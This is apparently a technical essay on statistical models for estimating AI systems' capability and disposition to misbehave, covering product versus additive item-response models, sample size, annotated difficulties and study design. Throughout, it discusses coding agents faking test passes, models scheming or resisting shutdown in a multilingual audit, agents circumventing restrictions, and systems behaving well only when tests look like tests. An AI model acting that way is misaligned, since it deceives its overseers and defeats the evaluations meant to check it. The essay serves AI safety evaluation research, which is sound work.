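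The Metropolis–Hastings Robbins–Monro algorithm (MH-RM) alternates between sampling plausible traits for every test-taker and moving the item parameters a little in the direction that makes the responses more probable given those traits. The moves shrink over time so that the estimates settle. In *Maximum-Likelihood Estimation of Noncompensatory IRT Models With the MH-RM Algorithm*, Chalmers and Flora (2014) found that MH-RM generally did not recover the item parameters accurately, but the model they estimated with it still fitted the data and estimated abilities better than a competing model. According to Tamano and Mochihashi, Wang and Nydick compared MH-RM with MCMC directly and found MCMC more accurate across a variety of conditions.

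Tamano and Mochihashi use a variational method, in which they approximate the complicated posterior over each learner's skills with a normal distribution. They choose the normal distribution's mean and covariance to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how much distributions differ. They then estimate the item parameters in a separate step that averages over draws from these normal distributions.

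The posterior is hardest to approximate for failures, which correspond to safe runs here. A safe run in a joint scenario may come from low capability or low disposition, so the true posterior can have two peaks. In one of Tamano and Mochihashi's examples, their normal distribution covered both peaks, while the Laplace approximation, a standard alternative, covered only one. An evaluator who used the Laplace approximation could become confident in just one of the two explanations. But a single normal distribution that covers both peaks also has to put much of its probability between them, where the true posterior may have little.

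Their main recovery study simulated 1,000 learners, each answering 20 of 45 questions. Ten questions required only the first skill, ten only the second, and 25 both. The table gives average absolute errors when the learners' initial skills had a standard deviation of 1. "Free" means the method estimated the discriminations, using a prior that matched the distribution they came from.

| True discriminations | Fitted model | Error in skills | Error in difficulties |
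|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | Product, fixed at 1 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| All 1 | Additive, fixed at 1 | 1.19 | – |
| Varied | Product, free | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Varied | Product, fixed at 1 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The additive model's error was more than three times the product model's, mostly because it generally underestimated the skills. Its skill estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true skills, compared with 0.86 for the product model, so it ranked the learners almost as well. In a larger simulation with 100 skills, the correlation was 0.59 for the additive model and 0.80 for the product model.

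The last two rows show that estimating the discriminations made the skill estimates worse, even though the true discriminations varied. The estimated discriminations were off by 0.225 on average, while assuming that each was 1 gave an error of 0.209. If 1,000 learners are too few to improve on that assumption, 40 AI systems almost certainly are too. The evaluator should probably fix the discriminations at 1 or give them a very tight prior. In another simulation, where the true discriminations averaged about 1.5, a moderately loose prior did slightly better than fixing them at 1, so both are worth trying.

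On real data, the product model improved prediction only very slightly. Tamano and Mochihashi used records of 4,106 students on an online mathematics system to predict whether each student would answer the next question correctly. The product model ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 76.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the additive model. The difference was statistically significant but too small to justify using a model that is harder to fit if prediction were the only goal.

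### Forty systems instead of a thousand students

Item difficulties are estimated more precisely when more systems face each item, and a system's trait is estimated more precisely when it faces more items. *Simulation-based checks of Rasch diagnostics* simulated a one-trait test with 400 people and ten items, and the root mean square error was 0.11 for the items but 0.83 for the people. AI studies often have more items than systems, so their item estimates are the less precise ones.

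With only a small set of systems, estimates of item difficulty would be imprecise even if the evaluator knew every system's traits exactly. For a single-component item with a discrimination of 1, the standard error of the difficulty would be at least 0.32 with 40 systems, compared with 0.06 with 1,000. For b_D in a joint scenario where C and D are both 0.7, it would be about 0.54 with 40 systems and 0.11 with 1,000, even if b_C were also known. The real errors would be larger, because the evaluator has to estimate the traits and b_C from the same responses.

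Forty AI systems may also provide much less information than 40 independent ones, because models from one developer often share training data, methods and safety policies, and some are fine-tuned copies of the same base model. If the 40 systems come from eight families of five, and dispositions within a family correlate at 0.7, the average disposition across all 40 is only as precise as an average of about 11 unrelated systems. At a correlation of 0.3, it is as precise as an average of about 18. The formula is N / (1 + (m − 1)r) for N systems in families of m with correlation r.

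One way to handle this is to model each system's disposition as a family average plus an individual deviation, and to estimate both. With only eight families, the spread between them will be uncertain, so the choice of prior for it matters. Systems in a family may also react alike to one particular scenario, for example because their developer trained them all on similar cases. A family average can't represent that, so the model would need an extra term for each combination of family and scenario. To find out how well the fitted model predicts the behavior of a new developer's systems, the evaluator should hold out entire families, as Zhang and colleagues did.

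Running each scenario many times is inexpensive, but it addresses a different problem, the uncertainty about a system's misbehavior rate within each scenario. Suppose a system misbehaves in 30% of runs on average, and its true rate varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The table shows the standard error of its estimated average misbehavior rate over all scenarios of that kind.

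| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 6.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

Using ten times as many scenarios cuts the error by almost two thirds without increasing the total number of runs, whereas running the same ten scenarios ten times as often barely reduces it. A model that treats 10,000 runs as independent responses will give a standard error that is far too small. Adding a random deviation for each system-scenario pair fixes this, because repeated runs then mostly narrow the estimate of that deviation rather than the estimate of the trait.

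The agents in Tešić and colleagues' data competed in Melting Pot, a set of simulated social environments. Most played 80 episodes of each of 51 scenarios. Averaging every five episodes gave each of these agents 816 scores, 16 per scenario. The product model had no term for individual scenarios, so it treated the 16 scores from one scenario as separate evidence about the agent's abilities.

The same issue affects their test of the model's predictions. They fitted the model to 653 of the 816 scores and predicted the other 163. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, at least one scenario must have had scores in both sets. If they split the scores at random, nearly every scenario did. The test then measures how well the model predicts further episodes of scenarios it was fitted to, which is easier than predicting behavior in new ones.

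### Setting difficulties by annotation

If 40 systems are too few to estimate the difficulties, the evaluator can set them in advance by scoring the scenarios. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did this with trait bands from a written rubric. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, did it for a product of two abilities. Their method, called a measurement layout, is a diagram that connects a task's annotated features to a system's abilities and biases, and then to its performance. Each connection has a "linking function", a formula for how one quantity affects the next.

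Their first example uses the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which AI agents look for rewards in a simulated 3D arena. The researchers analyzed 68 entrants on 69 tasks. They described each task by how small the reward was, how far away it was, and where it was relative to the agent. An agent has to see the reward and also reach it, so there are two curves:

navigation = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + side effect)

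vision = σ(visual ability − smallness)

The variable "behind" is 0 if the reward is in front of the agent, ½ if it is to one side and 1 if it is behind. The side effect represents a preference for turning left or right. The model adds the terms inside the navigation curve, so a helpful bias can make up for a greater distance. It then multiplies the two curves, because good navigation doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward.

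An agent with a navigation ability of 2.5, a visual ability of 0.92 and no side bias faces a reward with a distance of 2 and a smallness of 0.5. If the reward is in front of the agent, the navigation factor is 0.62 and the vision factor is 0.60, which multiply to a success rate of 38%. If the reward is behind it, the navigation factor drops to 0.38 and the success rate to 23%. A final linking function mixes this success rate with a constant to allow for behavior that the features don't explain. The weight on the constant is the agent's noise level.

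Because the annotations fix the difficulties, the researchers could fit each agent separately, and adding a new system does not change existing scores. In the invented study, this would mean estimating two traits for each system from its 60 responses. The units are also easier to interpret. For example, an agent with a navigation ability of 2.5 has a 50% chance of reaching a reward 2.5 units straight ahead.

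The annotations do not determine the steepness of the curves, and the published formulas fix the slope at 1. Visual ability and smallness both range from 0 to 1.9. An agent with the highest visual ability would therefore pass the visual part of the easiest task only 87% of the time, yet the best entrants succeeded in 99% of all tasks. A study of misbehavior should choose a scale wide enough for the probabilities of both components to get close to 0 and 1, or estimate one slope per component from all the systems together.

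To test whether layouts describe agents correctly, Burden and colleagues split into two teams. One created 30 artificial agents for a test of object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. The other fitted a layout without knowing how the agents worked, and described about 75% of them correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in the estimates of object permanence was 0.28. That is poor, since always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.29 if the true values were spread evenly. For the 13 agents built only from features that the layout included, the error was 0.13.

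Most of the failures came from features missing from the layout. One agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups, but the layout had no feature for task type, so the fit indicated that the agent lacked object permanence. The layout also failed to identify "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with a simple strategy such as going to where the reward was last visible. Similarly, if an AI system behaves well only in scenarios that look like tests, a fit with no feature for realism would probably attribute its good behavior to a low disposition to misbehave.

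For misbehavior scenarios, annotators would score task demands to set b_C and incentives to set b_D. The evaluator should check how the two sets of scores are related before running any scenarios. If the hardest acts are also always the most tempting, the data may not separate the two traits. In the Melting Pot annotations, three of the 16 cooperation demands were present in exactly the same scenarios as each other, and another two also always appeared together. Tešić and colleagues had to drop the duplicates because no amount of data could have distinguished them.

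Their formula multiplies seven factors, one for each demand they kept. Each factor is the agent's ability if the scenario has that demand, or a base chance, ρ, if it doesn't. If ρ is 0.95, the predicted score in a scenario with none of these demands is 0.95 to the seventh power, or 0.70. With a Q-matrix, absent demands contribute a factor of 1 and a single separate term can represent the base rate, which is easier to interpret.

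Annotated difficulties contain errors. If the annotators scored every b_D too low by 1, every θ_D would also come out about 1 too low, and the ranking of systems would not change much. Errors that vary between scenarios matter more. If they have a standard deviation of 1, they flatten a curve with a slope of 1 to a slope of about 0.86, and treating the annotations as exact understates the uncertainty in the estimated traits. A compromise is to use each annotation as the center of a prior for the difficulty, with a standard deviation that reflects how far the annotators disagree. The responses can then correct the worst annotations without having to determine every difficulty on their own.

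### What to report

A disposition score needs a measure of how much the system's own responses contributed to it. The simplest is the posterior standard deviation of θ_D divided by its prior standard deviation. A ratio near 1 means the responses added almost nothing. Burden and colleagues published standard deviations for all 68 entrants, so we can calculate the ratio for real AI agents. Their priors were uniform, with standard deviations of 1.53 for navigation and 0.55 for vision.

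| Entrant | Success rate | Ratio for navigation | Ratio for vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ironbar | 99% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Juohmaru | 54% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| cocel | 36% | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| Octopus | 22% | 0.12 | 0.57 |

The entrant cocel had an estimated visual ability of 1.07, slightly above the middle of the scale, but the ratio of 0.93 means that this estimate mostly reflects the prior. Cocel navigated so badly that its failures revealed little about its visual ability. The same problem arises when measuring the disposition of a weak AI system.

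Weak navigation did not always have this effect. Octopus was even worse at navigating, but its ratio for vision was 0.57. An evaluator should calculate the ratio for each system instead of assuming that every weak system is unmeasured. A low ratio can also be misleading, as it is for ironbar, whose estimates are close to the top of both scales and are narrow partly because the prior allows nothing higher.

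If the prior is normal, a ratio of 0.71 means the responses and the prior contributed equal amounts of information. This is a reasonable cutoff for flagging a disposition as unmeasured, though any cutoff is a convention. A flagged system should not be ranked. The report can instead give a range for D, along with the capability estimate and the number of runs. After 100 safe runs, the system with a C of 0.05 described earlier had a ratio of 0.89 and the one with a C of 0.95 had a ratio of 0.50, so only the first would be flagged.

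When the model includes family averages or correlated traits, the original prior is the wrong baseline. Suppose a system's relatives all have a θ_D near −1. The fit may give the system a θ_D of −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, even if it has never had a usable opportunity to misbehave. Dividing by a prior standard deviation of 1 gives a ratio of 0.5, which makes θ_D look well measured. The evaluator can avoid this by refitting the model without the system's responses to any scenario that requires disposition, and using the resulting standard deviation as the denominator. If the new standard deviation is also about 0.5, the ratio is close to 1 and the evaluator flags the system.

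The evaluator should also show that the study could have recovered the right answer. Before running any scenarios, the evaluator can compare designs with a rough calculation. The table gives the expected posterior standard deviation of θ_D for two of the invented coding agents in the study with 60 scenarios, given a prior standard deviation of 1. The calculation assumes that the evaluator knows C and all the item parameters, that every b_D is 0, and that every discrimination is 1.

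| System | 15 disposition-only and 30 joint scenarios | 45 joint scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and inclined (C = 0.05, D = 0.6) | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Strong and inclined (C = 0.95, D = 0.6) | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The disposition-only scenarios determine whether the study measures the weak agent's disposition at all, but they make almost no difference for the strong agent. An evaluator who tried out the design only on strong systems would not notice that weak systems need these scenarios.

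A full simulation no longer assumes that C and the item parameters are known. The evaluator chooses true trait values for 40 systems, including some that are weak but inclined to misbehave and some that are strong but disinclined, and groups the systems into families like the real ones. They then simulate responses to the planned scenarios, fit the model as they plan to fit the real data, and repeat this a few hundred times. They report the average error and how often the 95% interval contains the true θ_D separately for each type of system, because averages over all 40 could hide a failure on the weak ones. With 200 repetitions, a correct method's interval should contain the true value about 92% to 98% of the time.

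Some of the simulated data should violate the fitted model's assumptions, for example by including annotation errors or a feature the model leaves out. Burden and colleagues' blind test is a good template because the people who fitted the model did not know what the other team had built. If the intervals for weak systems miss the true values much more than 5% of the time, the evaluator needs more disposition-only scenarios or wider priors before scoring real systems.

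## When multiplication is the wrong assumption

A simulation can show that a fitting method works when the product model is right, but not that the model is right for real AI systems. Systems might misbehave by accident, or an inclined system might search harder for opportunities than a disinclined one. Training that makes a system more skilled might also change its disposition. An evaluator can test for these possibilities because they produce different patterns in the misbehavior rates.

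### Misbehavior by accident

A confused coding agent might overwrite a test file while trying to repair the program. This takes no skill at spotting opportunities and no inclination to cheat. If g is the probability of such an accident in a run without deliberate misbehavior, the rate becomes

P = C × D + (1 − C × D) × g.

The table applies this formula to the four invented coding agents, with g at 2%.

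| Invented system | Rate without accidents | Rate with accidents | Accidental share of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and inclined | 3% | 4.9% | 39% |
| Strong and disinclined | 9.5% | 11.3% | 16% |
| Strong and inclined | 57% | 57.9% | 1.5% |
| Weak and disinclined | 0.5% | 2.5% | 80% |

Accidents make an unsafe run weaker evidence of disposition. If accidents can't happen, an unsafe run favors a D of 0.6 over a D of 0.1 by 6 to 1 for every agent. If they can, the ratio falls to about 5 to 1 for a strong agent and 2 to 1 for a weak one. Accidents also weaken the lower bound that a misbehavior rate sets on disposition. If they could explain the whole rate, D could be zero.

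The best reply is to keep the product for deliberate misbehavior and measure g separately. For example, the evaluator could give the agent the same bug and files but tell it that a hidden copy of the tests will decide whether the fix works. The agent then gains nothing by altering the visible tests, so most of the remaining alterations should be accidents. Having to estimate g as well makes the estimate of disposition less precise. With 1,000 runs of each scenario and a known C, the 95% interval for the weak, inclined agent's D would run from about 0.28 to 0.92. If accidents never happened, 1,000 ordinary runs would give an interval from 0.39 to 0.81.

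Strong systems may have accidents too. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides AI errors into bias, the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and variance, which resembles industrial accidents. In a synthetic environment, variance came to dominate as models grew larger. But variance is not an estimate of g. If a system misbehaves with probability p and safe behavior is correct, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p). Variance would therefore make up about 90% of the strong, disinclined agent's error, even if every violation were deliberate.

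Capability can also change the form of misbehavior. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tested ten model variants and found that Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 tended to get around restrictions in several steps, while DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller Qwen model broke them directly. R1 is a reasoning model built on V3, so its directness probably doesn't come from a lack of skill. If a scenario counts both forms as misbehavior, it has an easy route and a hard one, and a single b_C can't describe both. Evaluators can record which form occurred and treat each as a separate item.

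### More scheming in less-covered languages

*LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, July 2026) may show poor understanding leading to more misbehavior. The researchers tested one language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in six languages using Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model draws the tested model into a simulated scenario and another scores the transcript from 1 to 10. Across five behaviors, the average score was 2.07 in Chinese and English, which the researchers estimate make up most of the training data, and 2.77 in Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese and Vietnamese, or 34.2% higher.

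If the model understands those four languages less well, the product model with a constant D predicts lower scores in them, but the scores were higher. Accidental misbehavior could explain this, but the individual behaviors don't fit that explanation well. Self-preservation accounts for just over half of the gap, and a model seems unlikely to resist a shutdown through a misunderstanding. Encouraging a user's delusions seems much easier to do by mistake, yet its score was only 10% higher in the four languages.

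Truong and colleagues suggest that safety training may be weaker in languages with less data. That would be a difference in disposition, which the product model can accommodate. They also mention translation errors and possible bias in their single judge model. They did not test for confusion, although they note that the model does well on benchmarks in these languages.

The gap is also uncertain. The self-preservation averages are all within rounding of multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each came from only five conversations. The researchers report a p-value of 0.039 from a permutation test, which checks how often randomly reassigning the scores produces an equally large gap. But the test treated the 30 scores, one for each behavior in each language, as independent. There are only 15 ways to choose two languages out of six, so a test that kept each language's scores together could not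 give a p-value below 0.067. The study is therefore weak evidence for an accidental route. A comprehension check in each language, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran on Grok, would test this more directly.

### Searching for opportunities

The product model treats C as fixed by skill, but an agent that is inclined to cheat may look longer for a way to do it. If each search of the project has a 5% chance of turning up a usable cheat, an agent that searches once has a C of 0.05, while an equally skilled agent that searches 20 times has a C of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64. If the first agent has a disposition of 0.1 and the second 0.6, the first cheats in 0.5% of runs and the second in 38%. With a C of 0.05 for both, the product model would predict only 3% for the second agent.

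Here inclination makes up for a lack of skill, as in the compensatory model, but only within limits. If each search had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 20 searches would raise C to only about 2%, and even an agent with a D of 1 would rarely cheat.

An evaluator can handle this by treating the search as a separate step and recording how many files the agent opens or commands it tries. Disposition then enters the formula twice, once in how long the agent searches and once in whether it uses what it finds, but the probabilities of the steps still multiply. A simpler option is to allow every agent the same small number of actions, although this makes the test less like real use.

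Ordering an agent to search can also make the prediction too high. The disinclined agent might then have a measured C of 0.64, and multiplying this by its D of 0.1 gives a predicted cheating rate of 6.4% of runs, when the true rate is 0.5%. For a release decision, overestimating cheating is at least safer than underestimating it.

The length of a run also affects whether a test detects misbehavior. According to *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, many agents began with preparatory actions and revealed their intentions only in turns three to five, so a test that stopped after two turns would have scored them as safe.

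### Training that changes both traits

Forecasts of what a system will do after an upgrade usually assume that its disposition stays the same. Research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples causes much broader misbehavior, shows that this assumption is not always safe. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compares models misaligned by fine-tuning on trivia with models misaligned by fine-tuning on code. On a measure of how often they chose harmful options when asked about their intentions, the trivia models averaged 0.92 and the code models 0.19. Training can evidently change disposition a great deal, and how much depends on the training material.

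The product formula can still hold for a system both before and after training, but a forecast made before training can fail if the training changes D. The forecast of 57% for the weak, inclined agent after an upgrade assumes that its D stays at 0.6. The rate will instead be 19% if the training that raises its C to 0.95 also lowers D to 0.2, and 86% if it raises D to 0.9. An evaluator should repeat the disposition-only scenarios after any further training. Giving the agent better tools carries less of this risk because it doesn't change the model's weights.

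Multiplying capability and disposition would be harder to justify if nobody could change one without changing the other. Any prompt, tool or training run that improved results on capability-only scenarios would then also shift results on disposition-only scenarios. A correlation between the two traits across existing systems can't establish this, since it may only reflect how developers chose to train those systems.

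### Ability and motivation at work

Psychologists have long debated a similar multiplicative model of human performance. *Ability-personality interactions when predicting job performance* notes that the idea that performance equals ability times motivation has a long history. The reasoning resembles the argument about AI misbehavior, since an able worker who makes no effort gets nothing done. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018) also call this model noncompensatory in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*.

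A meta-analysis found little support for the assumption that ability and motivation multiply to produce performance. It used raw data or new calculations from earlier researchers to compare an additive regression with one that also included the product of ability and motivation. In 40 samples with 8,507 people, adding the product raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance from 0.56 to 0.58. Ability accounted for 60.1% of the explained variance, motivation for 30.5% and their interaction for 9.4%. The slope relating ability to performance was 0.22 among people with low motivation and 0.25 among people with high motivation. In about a quarter of the 67 analyses that allowed slopes to be compared, the slope fell by at least 0.10 as motivation rose, the opposite of what a product predicts.

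Vancouver, Carlson and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Moderated Multiple Regression*, argued that the conclusion that ability and motivation combine additively may not be valid. They simulated 1,000 cases in which performance was exactly ability times motivation, where both factors had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An additive regression explained 98% of the variance in performance.

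A little algebra shows why. If ability is 0.5 + x and motivation is 0.5 + z, their product is

0.25 + 0.5x + 0.5z + xz.

When x and z are around 0.1, the last term, which is the interaction, is tiny compared with the two before it. Even if ability and motivation were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the interaction would account for only a seventh of the product's variance. Finding a small interaction is therefore only weak evidence that ability and motivation don't multiply.

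Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*, replied that it was correct to credit the additive terms in the regression. They define a purely multiplicative effect as what remains after removing everything the additive terms can explain, which is a standard way to define an interaction. But in the noncompensatory model, the probability equals the product, which is the case Vancouver and colleagues simulated.

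The reply also reports tests of the interaction in 69 datasets. It was significant in only seven, and in two of those it went in the wrong direction. The samples averaged 215 people, enough to detect a gain of 5 percentage points in explained variance. In a pooled analysis, however, the interaction raised explained variance only from 20.2% to 20.4%, so most of the individual studies had no real chance of detecting it. The largest study, of 9,396 military trainees, also found no significant interaction, and sample size is a less convincing explanation for that result.

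The result may not carry over to AI systems, mainly because employers exclude the cases where the two models differ most. Van Iddekinge and colleagues accept that the multiplicative model would hold for someone with no ability or no motivation, but point out that organizations don't hire or keep such people. AI evaluators do test systems that almost never succeed at an act, and others that almost never choose it. The outcomes also differ, because a hard-working but less able employee can still earn a mediocre rating, whereas a mostly completed cyberattack may not count as an attack. The human studies also measured general mental ability, not the skill needed for a particular act.

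Van Iddekinge and colleagues expected a larger interaction in laboratory studies, where motivation can vary more, but it made up 2.3% of the explained variance there and 17.0% in studies of job performance. This is evidence against the idea that the interaction is small because workers vary too little in ability and motivation. However, they had excluded studies that deliberately widened the range of either one, so their laboratory samples may also have had few people at the extremes.

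The human evidence is a reason to expect an additive model to do well for AI systems that are all moderately capable and moderately inclined to misbehave. It is much weaker evidence about systems that are high in one and low in the other.

### What the fitted traits measure

Voudouris and colleagues have a more basic objection, which applies to both additive and product models. When the responses are the only source of information, an item counts as difficult because systems fail it, and a system counts as able because it passes items that others fail. The fit doesn't identify what makes an item difficult. Two items with the same difficulty may need different skills, and an evaluator can't use the estimates to write a new item of a chosen difficulty. Adding or removing systems also changes the estimates, even though it can't change what the other systems are disposed to do.

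On this view, a fitted θ_D summarizes past behavior but doesn't show which conditions cause a system to misbehave. This is a strong objection to fitting a product model to whatever benchmark results are available, because even with a good fit, the evaluator doesn't know whether changing an incentive would change the behavior.

Voudouris and colleagues accept that these limits are "not inherent to IRT [item response theory] as such". In their example from memory research, people memorize a list while also processing distracting items. Theory predicts that the task will be harder if the distractors are the items on the list in a different order. The difficulty then has a cause that researchers specified before seeing the scores. They also note that the Linear Logistic Test Model, which calculates difficulty from item features, can extrapolate to untested items. Embretson's general component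 model does much the same for each component of a product.

Designed variation can therefore answer the objection. The evaluator chooses one task demand and one incentive in advance, then tests a single system under every combination of the two. For a coding agent, the demand could be the number of files it has to edit to fake a pass, and the incentive could depend on whether a person will review the changes. If the product model holds with a C of 0.9 or 0.3 and a D of 0.2 or 0.6, the rates of cheating are:

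| | Changes reviewed | Changes not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Few files to edit | 18% | 54% |
| Many files to edit | 6% | 18% |

Removing the review triples the rate in both rows. An additive model instead keeps the odds ratio constant, so it would predict 43% from the other three rates, but the true rate is 54%. The evaluator would need about 1,400 runs of each combination to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. The design uses only one system, so the result can't depend on which other systems are in the study.

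The design still assumes that the review affects only disposition. An agent that expects a review might spend steps trying to hide its edits, which would make the cheat harder as well as less attractive. Voudouris and colleagues also point out that propensities may not rise steadily with an incentive, and that in some tasks too much honesty can be as unsafe as too little. A single logistic curve for D can't represent such a pattern, but the band model used for trait questions can.

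### Comparing the rival formulas

The rival formulas make similar predictions for strong agents and very different ones for weak agents. The table shows how the misbehavior rate changes when D rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The strong agent has a C of 0.95 and the weak agent has a C of 0.05. The last row differs from the others because a D of 0.6 also leads both agents to search 20 times instead of once.

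| Formula | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 9.5% to 57% (6 times) | 0.5% to 3% (6 times) |
| Additive | 9.5% to 57% (6 times) | 0.5% to 6% (12 times) |
| Product with 2% accidents | 11.3% to 57.9% (5 times) | 2.5% to 4.9% (2 times) |
| Product with longer search | 9.5% to 60% (6 times) | 0.5% to 38% (77 times) |

Researchers could hardly distinguish these formulas by studying only strong agents. They should therefore include systems whose capability and disposition are mismatched, particularly weak ones that often misbehave in disposition-only scenarios.

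The evaluator should also judge the formulas by their predictions for those systems. Holding out responses at random would probably produce a tie, since the additive and product models fit almost equally well on average. A better method is to fit each formula to the other systems' responses and to the mismatched system's results on single-component scenarios, then use it to predict how that system will behave in joint scenarios. If the product model predicts 3%, the additive model predicts 6% and the true rate is 3%, 400 joint runs will typically favor the product model by about 50 to 1.

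An evaluator who uses a hint or an incentive to vary only one component needs to check that the other stayed the same. For example, if an incentive also raises capability test scores, it has probably made the agent try harder, and the higher joint rate does not come from disposition alone.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) offers some methods for this. It measures a model's preference from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, then calculates how well that preference carries over into behavior such as a harmful tool call. Placing the scenario in a fictional context changed the preference. Giving the model tools, or only a partial view of the situation, changed how often it took the harmful action.

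A model may have a low rate of harmful actions because it refuses or because its responses never reach a resolution. For a weak agent, the reason is more informative than the rate. A refusal is some evidence of low disposition, while a run in which the agent gets lost is evidence only of low capability.
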